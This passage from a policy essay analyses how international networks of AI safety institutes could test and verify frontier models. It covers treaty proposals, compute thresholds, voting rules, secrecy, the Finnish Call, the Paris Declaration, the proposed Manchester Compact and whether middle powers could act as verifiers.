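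*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes more power. Developers that use more than a set amount of training compute would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

The treaty would have to set a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest, which matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, is 10,000 times the lowest. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so the treaty would need a quick way to change the threshold.

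The network would also have to decide who has to prove what. In the debate that Scholefield and colleagues review, one side argues that governments need tests convincing enough to justify stopping a developer, such as a trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a biological weapon. The other side argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe. If inspectors have to prove danger, they may finish their trial after the model is in use, but if developers have to prove safety with certainty, no model will pass. Agreeing on a maximum failure rate would be more workable. For example, a developer might have to show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of a specified kind. Ten institutes could confirm this with 3,000 trials in which the model gives no such help.

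A UN body would have the advantage that almost every country is already a UN member. But if enforcement went through the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

### Keeping secrets among ten governments

Developers have a legitimate reason to worry about who sees their models, though they can exaggerate this concern. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that companies can invoke trade-secret protection under the EU's AI Act with very little evidence, and that these claims can block or delay access to information.

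A network could reduce the problem by sending test questions to an institute that already has access to the model. Kenya would write 300 prompts in Kiswahili, and that institute would run them and send back the answers. The developer would have to consent, but it would still have only one outside team to trust. Kenya would have to trust the institute to run the prompts properly. It could partly check this by including some questions whose answers it already knew from the public version of the model.

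The network should not publish dangerous findings in full. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in hospital software, the testers can publish the model's success rate immediately and report the flaw to the software's maker. Members would get the method only if they needed it for their own defence. Secrecy should end on a fixed date unless the members vote to extend it, because governments will otherwise be tempted to label anything embarrassing "sensitive".

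Each extra member makes a leak more likely. If every member has a 1 percent chance of leaking something serious in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak is almost 10 percent with ten members and 18 percent with twenty. The network can keep the most sensitive records in one place, let members' staff read them there, and mark each copy to help trace leaks. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These channels are well tested, but Kenya and Singapore are not part of them.

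### Members that don't pay and members that give in

Free riding is a problem because published results also help governments that didn't pay for them. Suppose a test costs €600,000 and is worth €150,000 to each of ten governments. None of them would pay for it alone, though together they would gain a net €900,000. If they split the cost, each pays €60,000 and gains €90,000 overall, but each would do better if the other nine paid.

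The usual remedy for free-riding is to reserve some benefits for contributors. The network could publish summaries but give the full records and a say in what to test next only to members who contribute. Poorer members could contribute test questions, translations or graders instead of money. Safety warnings should go to everyone, because an attacker who breaks into a non-member's systems may use them to reach members.

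Pressure is harder to deal with, especially if the network can order a pause. Suppose ten institutes test a model independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of recognising an unacceptable danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If six votes are enough for a pause, the network stops a dangerous model 97 percent of the time and almost never stops a safe one. Now suppose the developer's government persuades four members always to vote no. The other six must then all recognise the danger, so the chance of a pause falls to 26 percent.

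With a threshold of four votes, the network would stop the dangerous model 90 percent of the time even if four members had given in. If nobody had given in, it would wrongly pause a safe model only about 1 percent of the time. A low threshold therefore protects well, provided that the tests are independent. Secret ballots would also help, since a government that cannot see how a member voted will find it harder to punish or reward that member.

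### When two institutes disagree

Suppose one institute finds no failures in 300 trials and another finds six in 300. If both had tested the same thing, the chance that all six failures would fall to one institute is about 3 percent. Chance could explain this, but the institutes probably used different model versions, settings or scoring.

When two institutes get different results for the same model, they should first exchange transcripts, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did to explain their different scores for Llama. If that does not explain the difference, a third institute can repeat the test with both set-ups. The network should publish both original results in the meantime. If a government must immediately make a decision that is hard to reverse, such as whether to connect the model to a power grid, it can use the worse result. It can leave smaller decisions until the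 difference is explained.

Averaging the two results would be a mistake because the average, six failures in 600, would describe neither set-up and would hide whatever caused the difference.

### Suppliers that choose their testers

A developer that wants to avoid criticism from the network can offer early access to one or two members, who would then risk losing it if they helped the others. In April 2026 the British technology secretary named France, Germany and Canada as partners in AI security, but said this work should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to Reuters. The Indian Express reported that the British tests in October involved the US government as well as the developers. Britain might be reluctant to risk that cooperation to help a country such as Australia.

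If a developer gives access to only some members, the network could require them to ask for permission to run the others' tests and to tell the others if the developer refuses. The others would then at least know what nobody had checked for them, and could take it into account when buying. This rule would be better than a promise to refuse any access not offered to every member, because the developer could respond to that promise by giving access to nobody, and the whole network would know less than before.

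### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments have recently put some of these ideas into joint statements. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
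2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

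The third demand comes closest to proposing an international verification body, but it only asks states to "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification. Enabling verification might mean sending inspectors or just publishing a method. The Call does not say what the thresholds should be or what should happen after the states have met.

The Finnish version of the Call has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the higher figure may count leaders instead of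 countries. Another country could have joined overnight, since the Call was open to further endorsements.

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Only five of the International Network's ten members had signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU through the Commission. The governments with the most testing experience had mostly not signed, while several signatories have no national testers.

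### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants from governments, companies, research and civil society, in person and by video. The US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

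The declaration is mostly a plan for shared methods and published results. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also agree to create a public repository, which could include attack methods for testing safeguards, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The declaration adds that the International Network can help make methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

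Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training. All signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they commit only to exploring whether this needs a new mechanism.

The promise on access is weaker than the Call's demand for mandatory testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that currently admits one favoured evaluator could continue to do so. The declaration sets no deadline, budget or host for the repository and does not define "non-sensitive". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that nobody has explained how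 the signatories will enforce their commitments.

Accounts of who signed conflict.

| State | Dutch government's list | BetaKit's list | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed | None against |
| Japan | Signed | Absent | Japan's government said it had not |
| Britain | Signed | Absent | Britain's account of the meeting doesn't mention signing |
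| Sierra Leone | Signed | Absent | Attended the meeting |

The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan had decided not to sign because it was too early to commit to a particular approach, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) also reports that Japan did not join. The nine states on the Dutch list are France, the host, and the eight whose leaders attended, so somebody may have copied the attendance list. If so, Britain and Sierra Leone may not have signed either. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says only that the prime minister joined the call and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute.

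The Dutch government lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit counts ten and reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company is on the Dutch list, but this matters less for the repository than Google's absence, because governments can test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's help.

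Of the six states that certainly signed, only Canada and France have their own seats in the International Network. The repository will need contributions from more experienced testers to be of much use. Japan could still contribute. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that Japan wanted to work more closely with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing.

### Steps since Paris

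The most concrete step since then came from Britain, where the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the compact. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. The third aim, independent checking, would support a verification network, but the announcement proposes no new body to run one.

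The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. If the offer includes running those countries' tests on unreleased models, it could make a real difference to the ones with no access of their own. Training courses and advice would add less to what the International Network already does. Burnham's office gives no terms for the offer, and the developers might have to agree to any testing of unreleased models.

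Britain's budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not specify how much is for testing.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. A compact with both would be worth far more than another statement by middle powers, but Britain may have to weaken the text to get them to sign. States that want shared testing sooner can start adding results for open-weight models to the repository now, without waiting until November 2027.

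### Whether middle powers could verify for the superpowers

Tran argues that the rivalry between the United States and China gives some middle powers an opening. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, even with access to its parameters, so people who want to trust it have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators can approve a drug based on trials and later monitoring without knowing exactly how it works. If the superpowers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a technically able state with connections to both could do some of the certifying, a role Tran calls "brokerage".

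South Korea, Singapore and India have shown that middle powers can bargain, write rules and influence an agenda. South Korea obtained temporary American exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore wrote a framework for governing AI that industry groups have adopted as a template. India used its leadership of the G20 in 2023 to steer discussions of AI towards economic development. None of these efforts involved checking a secret claim by one superpower for the benefit of the other, which would be much harder.

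The same examples give Beijing reasons to object to all three as verifiers. South Korea is a close American ally, Singapore's large data centres include sites run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and India has been moving closer to the United States on technology. Washington could object to South Korea because more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Tran acknowledges that South Korea's position is fragile, because in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the exemptions. A state with so much to lose would find it hard to publish a report that either superpower disliked.

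The superpowers may also prefer to verify each other directly. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases with no neutral state involved. Each government trusted its own people more than anyone else's. Cankaya's scheme for data centres follows the same principle by having each side bring its own machines. A third party would be one more government that could make a mistake, leak a secret or give in to pressure.

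Tran's argument is stronger where direct inspection would reveal too much. A neutral inspector could examine the secret data and report only whether it met the agreed terms. But the mutually verified data centre described earlier would automate this check, so neither side would have to trust a foreign official's discretion. The superpowers have less need for a neutral judge if that technology works, and if it doesn't, a middle power's inspectors will struggle to check the claim too.

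A panel chosen by both sides might be more acceptable than a single broker, but it could easily deadlock. After the Korean War, one side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to a supervisory commission and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed about what they could inspect, and the American-led command ended the commission's inspections in South Korea in 1956.

Middle powers therefore look more useful as hosts and suppliers than as judges. They could host a shared data centre, build simple monitoring devices to a public design, and guard the equipment. They could also certify commercial AI products for countries that buy from both superpowers. Those buyers can accept a good procedure without proof that the developer has no secret military project. A middle power that wants any of these jobs will need a reputation for treating both sides alike. It could start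 by running the same tests on American and Chinese open-weight models and publishing whatever it finds.
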